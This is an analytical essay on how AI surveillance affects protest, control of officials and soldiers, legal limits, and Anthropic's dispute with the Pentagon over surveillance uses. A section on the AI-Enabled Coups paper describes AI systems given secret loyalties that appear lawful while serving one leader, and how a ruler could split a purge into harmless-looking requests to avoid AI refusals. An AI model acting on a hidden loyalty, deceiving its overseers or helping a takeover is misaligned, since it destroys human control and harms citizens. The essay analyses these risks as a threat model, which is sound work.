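In their view, AI provides part of the Chinese state's coercive power, and repression provides part of the demand for AI. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its progress in AI.

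### Visible cameras and identification

Cameras can discourage people from protesting if they notice them, and can help the police identify people even if they don't. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* tries to measure these effects separately. It uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compares their positions with the locations of 136,330 protests. It also looks at which cities had bought face recognition.

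Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. The most heavily monitored places had fewer protests within 200 metres, with some signs that protesters had moved 200 to 400 metres away. Beyond 400 metres, the cameras had no effect. A government that puts cameras around a ministry may therefore reduce protests in the square in front of it while people gather a few streets away.

Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The proposed explanation is that face recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows. *AI-tocracy* also found that cameras did little without software to identify people, and this agreement is useful because the two studies measured cameras differently. But the comparison of cities shows only an association, since cities that buy face recognition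 may differ in other ways that affect protest. It also doesn't show what the police did about the people the software identified.

People may also get used to feeling watched. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied everyday compliance with the authorities, using two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with two national surveys. New surveillance significantly increased compliance at first, but the effect faded, and stepping up the surveillance did not bring it back.

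Chen and Zhan suggest that people behave better at first because they watch themselves and each other, but later get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. A man who stops dumping rubbish when a camera appears may start again after six months without a fine. If they are right, a government can't maintain compliance just by putting up more cameras. It would also have to punish people often enough to keep the risk believable, which takes staff and may cause resentment.

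This is consistent with the findings on face recognition. People who get used to cameras are deterred less by them, but the police can still identify an organiser and prevent her from attending a protest by detaining her that morning.

### Whether digital repression keeps rulers in power

Protest has become a greater danger to dictatorships. According to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. A tool that prevents protests is therefore more valuable to a dictator than it was when coups by insiders were the greater threat.

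Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression helps dictatorships survive. They built an index from six ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world. One rating covers the monitoring of social media, and the others cover censorship, shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives, so most of the index measures control of information rather than surveillance.

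When a dictatorship's score on this index rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the probability of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with a usual probability of 58%. Digital repression was also associated with more torture and political killing. A government that knows more about its opponents may find it easier to use violence against them.

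The evidence on regime survival is much weaker. Dictatorships that scored one unit higher on the index were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall in a given year, compared with a usual risk of 3.7%. But the result was not significant with other statistical methods. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within the same dictatorship over time, the effect was close to zero and insignificant.

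The comparison within dictatorships is more informative about cause. North Korea has the highest score on the index, but its regime had already lasted half a century when the data began. A government that is already secure may have the money, loyal officials and control of telephone companies needed to censor the internet. It would then score high and survive even if censorship did nothing to keep it in power. Tunisia's dictatorship also had one of the highest scores, but it fell to protests in 2011.

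Cambodia shows how hard it is to separate the effects of digital repression from those of violence. After a fraudulent election in 2013, thousands protested. The government used force against them, temporarily blocked Facebook and closed internet cafés in one province. In late 2014 it set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and flag opposition activity. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, which Frantz and colleagues present as a success for digital repression. But the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the monitoring team existed, and the violence may have mattered more than the digital repression.

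There may be an effect within dictatorships even though none was found. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, so a small change in risk would be hard to detect. A dictatorship may also increase repression because it is already in danger, which would hide any benefit to the regime.

### Evidence from before language models

Most of these findings concern technology older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, Xu questioned the students in the same year, and the study of dictatorships stops in 2017. The studies measured the effects of cameras, face recognition, censorship and internet shutdowns, but not of software that can read and understand what people write.

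The evidence suggests that such software might matter most where it helps police identify people and intervene. Monitoring had the clearest effect on protest under those conditions, and a much weaker effect where people only saw a camera. In Moscow, face recognition mostly found people whom the police already knew from earlier protests. A language model with access to private messages could find people who are planning to attend their first protest.

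AI monitoring might estimate who else would have to join a protest before a given person would. A message such as "I'll go if the nurses go" shows whose absence would keep the writer at home, which a list of everyone's opinions would not. With enough such messages, police could try to work out which few arrests would stop a protest, and make them before anyone had gone out. Nobody has shown that this works, and people who suspected they were being monitored this way would have good reason to make their plans in person.

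A method that reliably stops ordinary protests might still fail against one that threatens a government. *AI-tocracy* covers thousands of mostly local events, many of which would probably have ended without consequences. A revolution is rare and draws in people from every part of society, like the crowd of 70,000 in Leipzig. As such a crowd grows, many people are ready to join at each stage, so the police could detain hundreds without stopping its growth.

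## Monitoring and replacing officials, police and soldiers

When a crowd is too large for arrests, a ruler needs soldiers who will use force against it, and he may not find out whether they will until he gives the order. In smaller matters, he depends on policemen to make the visits their superiors order and on city officials to pass on complaints that embarrass their friends. AI could make him less dependent on these people's goodwill, either by watching them more closely or by doing their jobs.

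### How officials shirk and hide bad news

The Stasi had a principal-agent problem with officers who filled their quotas with useless informers, and any ruler who can't see what his subordinates do has the same problem. A simple model shows what monitoring changes. Suppose a job costs a policeman effort e, his superior catches him with probability q if he skips it, and the penalty is P. If he cares about nothing else, he does the job when:

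qP > e

Suppose a police officer dislikes a night patrol as much as a $10 fine. If his superior notices only one skipped patrol in 20, the fine for skipping must exceed $200 to make him go. If a GPS tracker exposes nine skipped patrols in ten, a $12 fine is enough. Better monitoring therefore lets a ruler get the same work with much milder punishments, which the police have less reason to resent.

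It is harder to stop officials from hiding bad news, because their superiors may not know that anything is missing. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, examined internal messages between a Chinese monitoring agency and senior officials, and found that the agency systematically concealed public online complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials. According to Stanford News (2018), accusations of embezzlement, graft or violence by city officials were less likely to reach their superiors than complaints about pollution or education policy.

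The agency protected particular officials, which counts against the more innocent explanations Pan and Chen considered, such as that the accusations were hearsay or too minor to report. An agency that only wanted to filter out hearsay would have no reason to do this. The study covers one agency, so it can't show how common the practice is in China.

These complaints were public, so a leader with a language model could have read them without relying on the agency. The model could sort thousands of posts by the official they accuse and show the leader which names keep coming up. That would remove one opportunity to hide bad news, but the accused officials would have more reason to stop people from complaining at all.

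### When police and soldiers refuse orders

Soldiers who refuse to fire threaten a ruler much more than police who skip patrols. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, either by refusing orders or by changing sides. This correlation probably overstates how often defection decides the outcome, because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing.

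One officer's refusal rarely stops a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, and in June the army cleared the city by force, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Mutinies depend on numbers much as protests do. A soldier who refuses is much safer if many others refuse too, because a ruler can't imprison a whole division and still have an army.

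Monitoring adds little against soldiers who refuse openly, because their commanders already know. It matters more against those who disobey covertly, by firing over people's heads, arriving late or claiming that a radio failed. Body cameras and vehicle trackers would expose many of these evasions, leaving reluctant soldiers to choose between obeying and open mutiny. More would probably obey, but those who couldn't bring themselves to shoot would have to mutiny, which is more dangerous than covert disobedience for both them and the ruler.

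A ruler can also avoid the problem by never giving such an order. The US Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) argues that digital censorship and surveillance give protesters fewer opportunities to win over people loyal to the regime. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication about protest movements, explains one way this could happen. If police stop a protest before it starts, soldiers have less contact with activists and don't have to carry out a massacre that might make them mutiny.

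Neither publication measures how many defections this prevents, but the Moscow metro detentions show why the effect is plausible. Those officers only had to hold someone for a few hours and then release him, which an officer who would never shoot into a crowd might do every week.

### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Insiders have overthrown far more dictators than crowds have, so rulers also protect themselves against their own forces. Coup-proofing means organising the army, police and intelligence services so that none of them can easily seize power. A ruler may set up rival agencies with overlapping duties, give them separate chains of command and choose commanders for loyalty instead of ability. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had an army, a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard to protect against both, and several intelligence services that watched all three.

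The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that rulers who guard against coups by splitting their security forces into rival agencies, or by recruiting only from one trusted group, learn less about the public. Rival agencies withhold information from each other, and an agency drawn from one group has few people who can move unnoticed among everybody else. Because such forces can't tell opponents from bystanders, they use more violence against both. A single agency that recruits widely would know more and could repress more selectively, but it could also overthrow the ruler more easily.

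Greitens argues that a new ruler organises his forces against either a coup or a popular revolt, depending on which seems the greater threat when he takes power. The main evidence comes from dictatorships in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines.

AI might let a ruler combine his agencies' information without combining their forces. Suppose military intelligence has heard a colonel complain about the president, the police know the colonel keeps meeting a banker, and the tax office knows the banker is moving money abroad. No agency alone has enough information to suspect a plot. If the president had a database that joined all three records and only he could search it, he could see the connection while keeping his armed units as divided as before.

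But people would still have to run the database, and they would learn which generals the president suspects. They could warn those generals, invent evidence against a rival or remove their own names. The president could appoint a second team to check the first, but the two teams might start hiding things from each other, as rival agencies do. AI would make the trade-off less severe but would not remove it.

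False positives are also more dangerous among generals than among ordinary citizens, because generals command troops, and this makes the calibration dilemma especially severe. Suppose a country has 500 senior officers, of whom five are planning a coup, and software flags 90% of plotters and 5% of loyal officers. On average it would flag 4.5 plotters and about 25 loyal officers, so only about 15% of the flags would be right. Dismissing everyone on the list would leave the army short of experienced commanders, and a loyal general who learned he was on it would have a good reason to start plotting.

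A careful ruler could avoid some of this danger by quietly moving suspects to posts where they command nobody. Monitoring software might also deter plots that it is too inaccurate to detect. Planning a coup means asking other officers to join, and an officer who thinks the software might pick up the conversation may never raise the subject.

### China's monitoring of its grid workers

The best evidence on how the people who monitor the public are themselves monitored comes from a much lower level, China's grid workers. *Weaving the Net*, a study of grid workers in Shenzhen, describes how each one collects data in an assigned area and enters it into a mobile device. In June 2020 the central government formally recognised the job as a profession. The official job description covers public facilities and the city environment as well as "social management issues", so grid workers deal with far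 more than dissent.

The sociologist Han Zhang observes that information alone doesn't prevent a protest, because someone has to act on it. Grid workers and local police may avoid risky interventions or neglect tedious tasks, and their superiors used to have little chance of noticing. Chinese cities now use GPS, body cameras and AI-powered platforms to watch their own staff. A grid worker has to carry a phone that tracks his movements, and he has to upload live photos to show that he is on patrol.

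Zhang calls this arrangement a "two-layer panopticon", in which one layer of surveillance covers the public and the other covers the people who watch the public. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary of the research from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, describes how his team tested the idea by collecting 51,611 government procurement contracts. The contracts show where authorities bought tools to monitor citizens and where they bought tools to monitor staff. Cities that introduced digital monitoring of grid workers had a "statistically significant decrease" in protests. Zhang concludes that each layer can reduce protest without the other, and that the two may reinforce each other.

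This is unusually direct evidence that technology can ease the principal-agent problem in repression. The effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it may be small, and the summary does not give its size. Cities that monitor their grid workers may also have more ambitious leaders who prevent protests in other ways.

Coercion may not explain all of the decrease. Grid workers also mediate conflicts, so a worker who can no longer skip his rounds may settle a quarrel between neighbours before it grows into a protest. If so, monitoring the workers made the local government better at dealing with grievances as well as at stopping aggrieved people from protesting.

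The Population Studies and Training Center goes too far when it describes Zhang as arguing that China has "solved" the shirking problem. A GPS trace and a photo can show that a worker stood outside a flat, but not that he asked the right questions or reported the answers honestly. The exhausted officials in Xinjiang who asked missing villagers whether they had been in their fields could have passed a GPS check. A language model could catch some of this, for example by spotting reports with identical wording, but a worker could use one to vary the wording.

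Zhang also argues that monitoring staff appeals to dictators because it is easier, cheaper and more acceptable to the public than monitoring the whole population. This seems right, since many people in democracies also carry a work phone that their employer can track, and voters may well like the idea of officials who can't avoid their duties.

### Disputed reports of loyalty monitoring in the United States

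The discretion that lets officials frustrate a dictator can also protect a democracy. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes bureaucrats who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate as long-standing "quiet sentinels" of democracy, and warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to find and remove them. An elected government may see the same behaviour as sabotage of policies that voters chose. Monitoring software gives whoever controls it a better chance of getting their way, whether or not the officials' resistance is justified.

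In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described alleged AI monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Two people with knowledge of the matter said Trump appointees had warned EPA managers that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to search staff communications, including Microsoft Teams chats and calls, for hostility to Trump or Musk. A third source gave a similar account, but Reuters could not independently confirm the monitoring.

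An EPA employee gave the press a similar account. The Guardian's *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy* reports that managers told staff at a meeting that DOGE was scanning for "anti-Musk, anti-Doge, or anti-Trump statements". But the managers may only have been repeating what the appointees had told them, so the two reports could have the same source.

An EPA spokesperson told The Guardian that the story was "fake news" and that the agency was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries, a list that leaves out written messages. In a later statement to Reuters, the agency said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly address whether it was using AI to monitor staff.

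Some retellings went further than the evidence. The Daily Beast's *Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon* said that officials were using Musk's chatbot Grok to weed out employees, but Reuters, which had reported that DOGE used Grok heavily, could not establish how. Two advocacy groups, PEER and EPIC, later requested government records on the alleged monitoring. PEER asked for any keyword alerts and any scores rating employees on "agency alignment", but its request doesn't show that such scores exist.

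The warnings could have affected staff even if no monitoring software was running. One manager reportedly told employees to be careful about what they said, typed and did. CNN (2025) spoke to a federal employee in Nevada who had begun avoiding words that might stand out in Teams messages. State Department staff had received a notice on their phones that their network traffic "may be monitored or modified". A department spokesperson said that enrolling a personal phone was voluntary and that there had been no significant recent changes to the policy, but people who already expect loyalty checks can see even a routine security notice as one.

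Officials who criticise the government openly are much easier to find. In July 2025 the EPA put 139 employees on leave after they signed a letter that sharply criticised the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership* (2025). The agency did not need AI to identify them because they had given their names. It said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for officials who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda.

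Politicians can also monitor members of their own party. Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* describes how an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, used Anthropic's AI agent Claude to build a program that tracked House Democrats' public statements. It drew on tens of thousands of posts bought from X. The program was meant to improve Jeffries's messaging, and his office said the aide had built it in a personal capacity without the office's involvement. Although it was not a loyalty test, it shows that one aide can build a tool for monitoring a party's members, and a different instruction could make it rank them by how often they disagree with their leader.

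### From watching staff to replacing them

A closely watched official can still refuse an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next in line carried out the order. The refusals caused a public outcry and added to the pressure that forced Nixon from office ten months later.

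*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions this case as an example of how human reluctance limits leaders. It argues that very advanced AI could remove that limit by doing the work of officials, police and soldiers. A small group, or even one person, could then seize power without winning over many supporters, even in an established democracy.

They are writing about AI far more capable than today's, which would surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. To show how large an AI workforce might be, they estimate that by 2030 the biggest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run:

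10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, or 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

Even the lower figure is more than ten times the Stasi's full-time staff, and the copies would work around the clock. For this estimate, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI matches the brain's efficiency, without deriving a forecast that it will. They consider the higher figure more plausible.

Such a workforce could be dangerous if its systems reliably served one leader's wishes, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems to be deployed across the whole executive branch that put his directives first and only minimally check their legality. When officials resign in protest, he replaces them with more AI. Even if the army remains human, he now has a civil service that will compile lists of opponents, cut off their benefits and watch the remaining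 officials, all without leaking or stalling.

The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has its systems build the next generation to appear to obey the law but serve him. Each generation builds the next the same way, until a government buys the result. If the government used it to check generals for disloyalty, the system could protect officers who were working with the company and report those who weren't. The president would believe he had solved his principal-agent problem, but he would now have the same problem with the AI system and be unable to see it.

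Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI systems and use them to plan a takeover or hack into military robots that others had deployed. They might not need many robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Engineers, suppliers and rivals

A ruler who replaces thousands of informers with one AI system still depends on whoever maintains it and supplies its parts. China's Communist Party hires companies to monitor public opinion because watching so many people online is technologically demanding, according to a July 2026 article listed by the Journal of Democracy. Geedge's researchers couldn't get enough chips.

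Each of those people also has more power to stop a ruler than an informer did. The Stasi could lose any one of its 189,000 informers without much harm, but a system that only 20 engineers understand could fail if a few of them walked out. However, far fewer people are in a position to stop the ruler, and 20 people are much easier to pay well, watch closely and choose for their loyalty than 189,000.

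Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could eventually replace the engineers too, because companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their own research. They acknowledge that it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work, but once AI did that work, there might be no human left to notice. This reply answers the objection only if AI can also replace the people who run data centres and make chips, some of them in countries the ruler doesn't control.

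Rivalry could be a stronger check. If the army, the intelligence service and two AI companies each control capable systems, any of them might expose or resist a takeover by another. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is significantly greater with only one leading AI project, but they still see a serious risk with several. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, or a government could merge the projects. Much of the argument depends on how far one company could pull ahead, which is uncertain. Having several companies would also help little if they all sold their systems to the same president and let him decide how to use them.

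A ruler's allies, such as his generals and ministers, also have reason to resist because they should see the danger and remove him before he has enough machines to replace them. By Svolik's reasoning, this would be their last chance, because their threat to replace him restrains him, and they would lose that threat once he could replace them.

Allies might miss the preparations for a coup because automation may come gradually and for ordinary reasons, such as an army's fear of falling behind a foreign rival or a ministry's wish to cut costs. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotter is someone who at first wants much less power. If no single step looks like preparation for a coup, allies have no obvious moment to act. A general who objects to a new drone unit would also have to justify leaving his country with a weaker army.

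### Orders that an AI system might refuse

Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. If they succeeded, these systems might be a better check than people, because they have no families or careers to threaten. They would also all refuse together, whereas human soldiers have to guess what the others will do.

Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, and they recommend that developers train them to follow the law. But they doubt that this will reliably prevent a coup. In their military scenario, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A leader has some legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis courts and parliaments may disagree about what is legal. During a war, leaders may also rush AI systems into use with fewer people checking them.

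AI systems can also be easier to deceive than people. A soldier outside parliament can see that there is no riot, but a system that relies on its operators for information might accept a false report of one. Davidson and colleagues add that operators could train the system further on false claims.

The difficulty starts earlier with monitoring, because many of the tasks look harmless. "Find the officers who missed three patrols" and "summarise what staff think of the new policy" are ordinary management requests. A ruler could divide a purge into a hundred such requests and give the results to a human who knows what they are for. In an autocracy, he might not need to disguise the purpose, since the law may require what he wants. He could also use a model that anyone can download and modify, as the contractors behind the "Peer Review" code did, though it might be less capable than the best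 models.

Refusal by AI systems may work better against unlawful orders to use force than against unlawful surveillance, because orders to use force are harder to disguise. An AI system that controls armed drones should recognise an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, if its cameras show the crowd, more easily than it could work out what a list of names is for.

### Arrests and guards

A loudspeaker can replace the person who tells someone to go home, but people are still needed to make them go or to hold a prisoner. An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes Chinese neighbourhoods where the authorities give residents reminders through a system nicknamed "cloud speakers", while people in red armbands or vests patrol the streets, ready to step in when necessary.

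Davidson and colleagues expect robots to close this gap eventually. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot currently costs $18 an hour to operate, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. The 420,000 hours of work needed to detain the Leipzig marchers would then cost about $7.6 million at the current rate and less than $420,000 at the lower one, which a state could afford.

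Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that robots need significant technological progress before they can match humans at every task, which is an obstacle to replacing police and soldiers. Pulling a struggling man out of a crowd without killing him is probably one of the harder tasks. Killing him would be easier to automate, so a ruler could have drones able to massacre a crowd without human soldiers before he had robots able to make arrests. Using the drones would remove the risk that troops refuse to fire, but he would lose the advantage of targeted repression, which is that few people see it.

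Until then, a government can rely more on punishments that take less physical work to enforce, such as the travel ban that the Russian photographer Vlad received through an app. But a human guard would still have had to stop him if he had tried to walk across the border.

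## Laws, courts and companies as limits

Legislatures, courts and suppliers can also restrict how a government uses monitoring software, but only if someone the government doesn't control finds out about an abuse and has the power to stop it.

| Limit | What it forbids | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant rules | Demanding some private records without a judge's approval | Judges, usually after an arrest | Agencies buy the records instead |
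| Section 702 of US intelligence law | Aiming warrantless foreign surveillance at Americans | A secret court and government auditors | Officials search the collected messages for Americans |
| EU AI Act | Most live face recognition by police in public places | Courts and national regulators | Police search recordings later, or a government invokes national security |
| A supplier's usage rules | Uses the company won't support | The company | The customer goes elsewhere, or the company can't see the use |
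| US chip export controls | Shipping advanced chips to certain countries and companies | The US Commerce Department | Foreign companies rent the chips abroad |

### American warrants and the data market

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. For decades courts held that it didn't protect records people had handed to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that exception in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant, and the Court ruled by five votes to four that they needed one. The ruling covers a week or more of past location records from a phone company, but it did not decide whether police need a warrant for many other kinds of records.

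One of the hardest questions since then concerns geofence warrants, which order a company to list the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Police use them to identify people they have no names for, as they did with the phones near two protests in the Novak example. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that such warrants are unconstitutional. A year later the federal appeals court in Richmond let prosecutors use evidence from such a warrant against Okello Chatrie, a bank robber, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear his case. Google, which used to receive most of these warrants, has moved location histories onto users' own phones, so it no longer has a central record to search.

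Rules on what data police may demand don't settle what data they may buy. Agencies can buy phone location data from brokers without notifying a judge or the phones' owners. The Defense Department and other federal agencies maintain that such purchases are lawful. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for them, but the Senate never voted on it.

Enforcement is weak even where a warrant is clearly required. Judges usually examine a search only when prosecutors use the results in court. If the police use a list of phones only to decide whom to visit at home, there may never be a trial where anyone could object. New tools can also spread before courts have considered them, and Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon argue in their Cato Institute commentary that this has happened with Flock's number-plate readers.

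### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies compel American companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the general rules for up to a year at a time. Officials may not target Americans, but they do collect messages that Americans send to targets. The FBI can search part of that collection for a particular American without a warrant.

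An opinion from that court, released in 2023, disclosed that FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. They had also run a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Nobody outside the government could have detected these searches. Government auditors found them because the system kept a log, and the court then made the FBI tighten its rules. The number of searches fell sharply afterwards, so oversight had an effect, though long after the protests.

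In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant for most searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years, to April 2026, with stricter internal approvals. Because the surveillance court's yearly approvals can outlast the statute, a lapse wouldn't stop collection immediately. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York found that searching for an American's communications without a warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she did not exclude the evidence.

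### The European ban on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act has banned most "real-time remote biometric identification" by police in public places since February 2025. This means comparing the faces of passers-by with a database as they walk past, which is how the Moscow metro system works. The Act allows it for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
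- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- locating suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants to use these exceptions has to pass its own law. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Under these rules, police could not lawfully scan a crowd for people who had attended an earlier protest.

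Police could still record the crowd and search the footage the next day. The EU's AI Act treats that as a high-risk use, with weaker restrictions that don't apply yet. The Act also bans software that infers political opinions from biometric data such as faces, but the ban doesn't cover language models that infer them from posts.

In 2025, Hungary tested the AI Act's distinction between live face recognition and face recognition done afterwards. Parliament allowed the police to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway, which was a minor offence punishable by a fine. Live scanning for such an offence would clearly fall outside the Act's exceptions. Critics argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to count as live, but the government could answer that police were submitting still pictures afterwards. By most estimates, at least 100,000 people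 marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not fine the marchers, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the AI Act.

The larger gap is that the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, write that this exemption leaves the area open to challenge and interpretation. A police force that treats protesters as ordinary offenders has to follow the Act, but an intelligence service that calls the same people a threat to the state may not have to. National courts and the European Court of Human Rights can still review the service's actions if somebody learns of them.

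Barez and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, list other failures of legal limits in democracies. They say, for example, that oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data under British and French interception laws. They also describe an EU working group's 42 recommendations, which included mass retention of telecommunications data and ways around encryption, and became public only after a leak in 2024.

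Their list makes legal limits look somewhat weaker than they are. It includes SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for welfare fraud, but a court in The Hague stopped the government from using it in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. They also present Britain's Investigatory Powers Act as restoring bulk interception after the European Court condemned it, but Parliament passed the act in 2016, two years before the ruling, which concerned an older law. Courts intervened in both cases, though years after the surveillance began.

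### The case for surveillance powers

Defenders of these powers say they have saved lives. In 2009 the National Security Agency was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email under Section 702 when it intercepted a message from Najibullah Zazi, a man in the United States, asking how to mix explosives. He had planned to bomb the New York subway. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, cited the case in 2014 when it judged Section 702 valuable against terrorism.

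Earlier that year the same board examined a programme that collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. The contrast supports powers that start from a suspect, as Section 702 did with the courier, over powers to search everyone for signs of guilt. It also fits the arithmetic of rare traits, because terrorists are even rarer than protest organisers.

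The argument about violent crime is similar. London's Metropolitan Police said in 2025 that live face recognition had led to more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024, some of them for rape and other serious violence. The figure doesn't show how many of those people the police would have caught without it. But a victim's family could reasonably object if officers ignored a camera match for a wanted rapist.

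Many defenders of monitoring accept independent approval, restriction to serious crimes, short retention periods, and a log of who searched for whom and why. They disagree with civil liberties groups mainly about requiring a warrant for each search of data the government already holds. Intelligence officials say that warrants would be too slow and that they often lack the evidence to get one early in an inquiry. The amendment that failed in 2024 made an exception for emergencies, which addresses the objection about delay better than the one about evidence.

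These safeguards also need people to apply them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the oversight board, leaving it without the quorum it needed to start new investigations. A ruler who wants to misuse a surveillance power can often weaken its overseers first, and most voters will not notice.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the language model Claude, tried to impose a limit that the law did not. It had worked with the Pentagon since 2024 as a subcontractor of Palantir. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company had been the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

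Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance uses was already public in September 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as a new kind of concern about privacy. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company refused to let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Platformer. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that officials accused the company of trying to "personally control" the armed forces. Officials also insisted anonymously that the dispute was not about what Anthropic said it was.

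Scientific American reported during the standoff that three other companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, though their models were not yet running on classified networks.

The dispute then moved quickly, according to the court records summarised by MINT Research:

- On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct companies whose products it considers essential to national security.
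- On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company on X of arrogance and betrayal.
- On 3 March, the department finalised a decision naming Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.
- On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the company, wrote to it about the contract: "I think we are very close here."
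- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on its central claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had broken the rules for administrative decisions. The government's whole justification rested on a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could alter its model during a military operation. But the government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach, change or shut down a model once the government is running it. Lin also asked why officials would threaten to declare a company essential to national security and then call it a danger to national security.

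Lin's judgment cancelled the designation, Trump's order to agencies and a ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. She refused a seven-day suspension of the judgment, and the government had 60 days to appeal. Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, which her judgment didn't cover. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation in April, heard arguments in May and had not ruled by the end of August. In mid-September a Pentagon official was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*.

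Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for criticising the government. It doesn't make mass surveillance illegal or oblige the Pentagon to accept a supplier's conditions, and agencies can still choose another company through the normal process.

The core disagreement was over whether the government or its supplier decides how agencies may use AI. As agencies read the law, it may be lawful for them to buy location records and have a language model list everyone who attended three protests. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would then allow this, while Anthropic's limit would not. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists warned during the dispute that AI could draw "incredibly detailed inferences about people" from data the government collects. The argument against supplier limits is that they can give an unelected company a veto over government policy, and voters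 cannot remove its chief executive as they can a president.

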